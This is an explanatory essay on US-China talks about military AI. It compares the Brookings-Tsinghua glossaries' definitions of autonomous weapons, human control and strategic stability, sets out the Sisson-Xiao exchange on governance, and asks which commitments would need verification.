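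China, the United States and Russia also issued a declaration that day that promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but included no new arms control agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026). After the September summit, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University had told ABC News that China and the United States both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes it hard "to take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

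### The unofficial talks

Chinese and American experts have been meeting for longer than officials have. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a Track II dialogue on AI in national security since 2019. It continued through the pandemic and a change of US president, while official talks stopped and restarted.

The participants found they needed to know what the other side meant by its terms, so each team wrote its own glossary. Brookings (2024) published the American one in August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. The Chinese experts published theirs in two parts. Writing separate glossaries lets the experts show where they disagree, instead of hiding it behind vague compromises in a single negotiated one.

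The American experts stress that their definitions are not official, although many come from government documents. They use the Pentagon's broad definition of an autonomous weapon, which includes weapons that an operator can override. China's diplomats propose banning only weapons that meet a set of criteria, including that nobody can stop them. The two governments could therefore agree to prohibit "unacceptable autonomous weapons" and mean almost entirely different weapons.

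The American glossary and China's 2022 paper also apply their requirements for human control at different moments. The glossary's definition of "meaningful human control" requires operators to make an informed decision, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have proper training and a well-tested weapon. It does not require that they be able to recall the weapon, whereas the Chinese paper allows a weapon to be kept only if it can be suspended. A missile that nobody can divert after launch could therefore meet the American definition if the officer who fired it knew the target. A drone that can be recalled could meet the Chinese condition but not the American definition if its operator knew little about the target.

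The term "strategic stability" also causes confusion. The American experts define it as a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational reason to start using force. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also includes arms race stability, so a build-up that gives neither side a reason to attack would damage stability by Cai's definition but not by the American one. When Chinese officials complain that an American system undermines strategic stability, they may mean that it forces China to build more missiles, and an American using the glossary could misunderstand the complaint.

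Some of the American definitions are precise enough that a Chinese expert who disagrees can propose a specific change. Under one definition, a risk is existential if the event would do lasting harm to at least a fifth of humanity, or would at once make at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable. The one-fifth threshold is debatable, and many writers reserve the term for human extinction or something close to it.

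The glossary also defines an "out of control AI-powered military crisis". The term covers both a technical failure that governments can't contain and a situation in which they no longer know which of their own actions will escalate the crisis, or whether the other side is escalating on purpose. The second danger comes from a lack of information, so a government could reduce it by explaining itself, even without changing its weapons.

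In November 2025 Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Xiao Qian of the Tsinghua centre published essays on what to govern first. Sisson proposed ranking the ways an AI-powered crisis might start and the ways governments might respond, then looking for those on which China and the United States could agree. She acknowledged that there is no accepted way to estimate how likely any such crisis is. Xiao praised the method in her reply, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), but thought the two countries would first have to escape their security dilemma. She called rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward".

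Xiao's argument depends on trust coming before rules. Even modest rules would then have to wait for better relations, and Beijing has often said much the same about crisis management. But Xiao doesn't insist on full reconciliation. She wants the discussion to start with Sisson's ranking of risks, and official channels to stay open "even in times of crisis". Her request to keep channels open also applies to her own government, because China has suspended talks and declined calls when relations were bad.

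She also wants the two countries to define "red lines". Xiao uses the phrase for sensitive areas in which the governments would not cooperate, whereas in talks about AI safety it usually means things that no system may do. The governments would agree not to keep enlarging the sensitive areas, and would work together on safety principles and best practices outside them. This would answer the Chinese complaint that Washington's idea of national security keeps expanding. It would also let either government exclude its weapons from discussion, and Xiao does not propose any inspection of the excluded areas.

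By September 2026 the exchange had produced a joint publication, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), in which an American and a Chinese author each give a view of what the two countries could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security. Which uses are acceptable is a more practical question than what a word means, and closer to what negotiators would have to settle. The following month, experts at Brookings discussed how to run the new official dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

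### Which promises need an inspector?

A promise needs verification when a government could gain by secretly breaking it. The 1972 biological weapons treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing it. A ban on useful autonomous weapons would create a similar temptation, and cheating would be easier because the forbidden part might be a software update. China's proposed ban avoids most of this problem only because armies have little use for the weapons it describes.

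Limits on computing would also need verification, but inspectors could at least count buildings and chips. Such limits are the most promising subject for a treaty on the largest civilian models, though they would do little about drones. The dispute over export controls also makes it hard to imagine China or the United States letting the other's inspectors into its data centres soon.

Other promises work without inspection. If a drone breaks a rule on distance, the other side can see it. If a government ignores an incident notice, the sender knows at once because it is waiting for an answer. Advice on testing can be useful even if the other side holds some of it back. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests, according to EconoTimes, that the two countries begin by sharing limited technical information that gives away nothing sensitive. They could do that despite their distrust, although he expects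 it to slow them down.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed to the UN Security Council that countries start with small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and finally set up a global alert system. Beijing and Washington have instead started with the alerts. That order is more realistic for two governments that won't let each other's inspectors in, because even a ban on biological weapons would need checking if it applied to states as well as terrorists.

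The alert channel will be useful only if someone answers. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow have long exchanged routine test messages to confirm that the line works before either government needs it. China and the United States could test the AI channel the same way without revealing anything about their weapons, and a missed reply would be an early sign that the agreement was not being followed.
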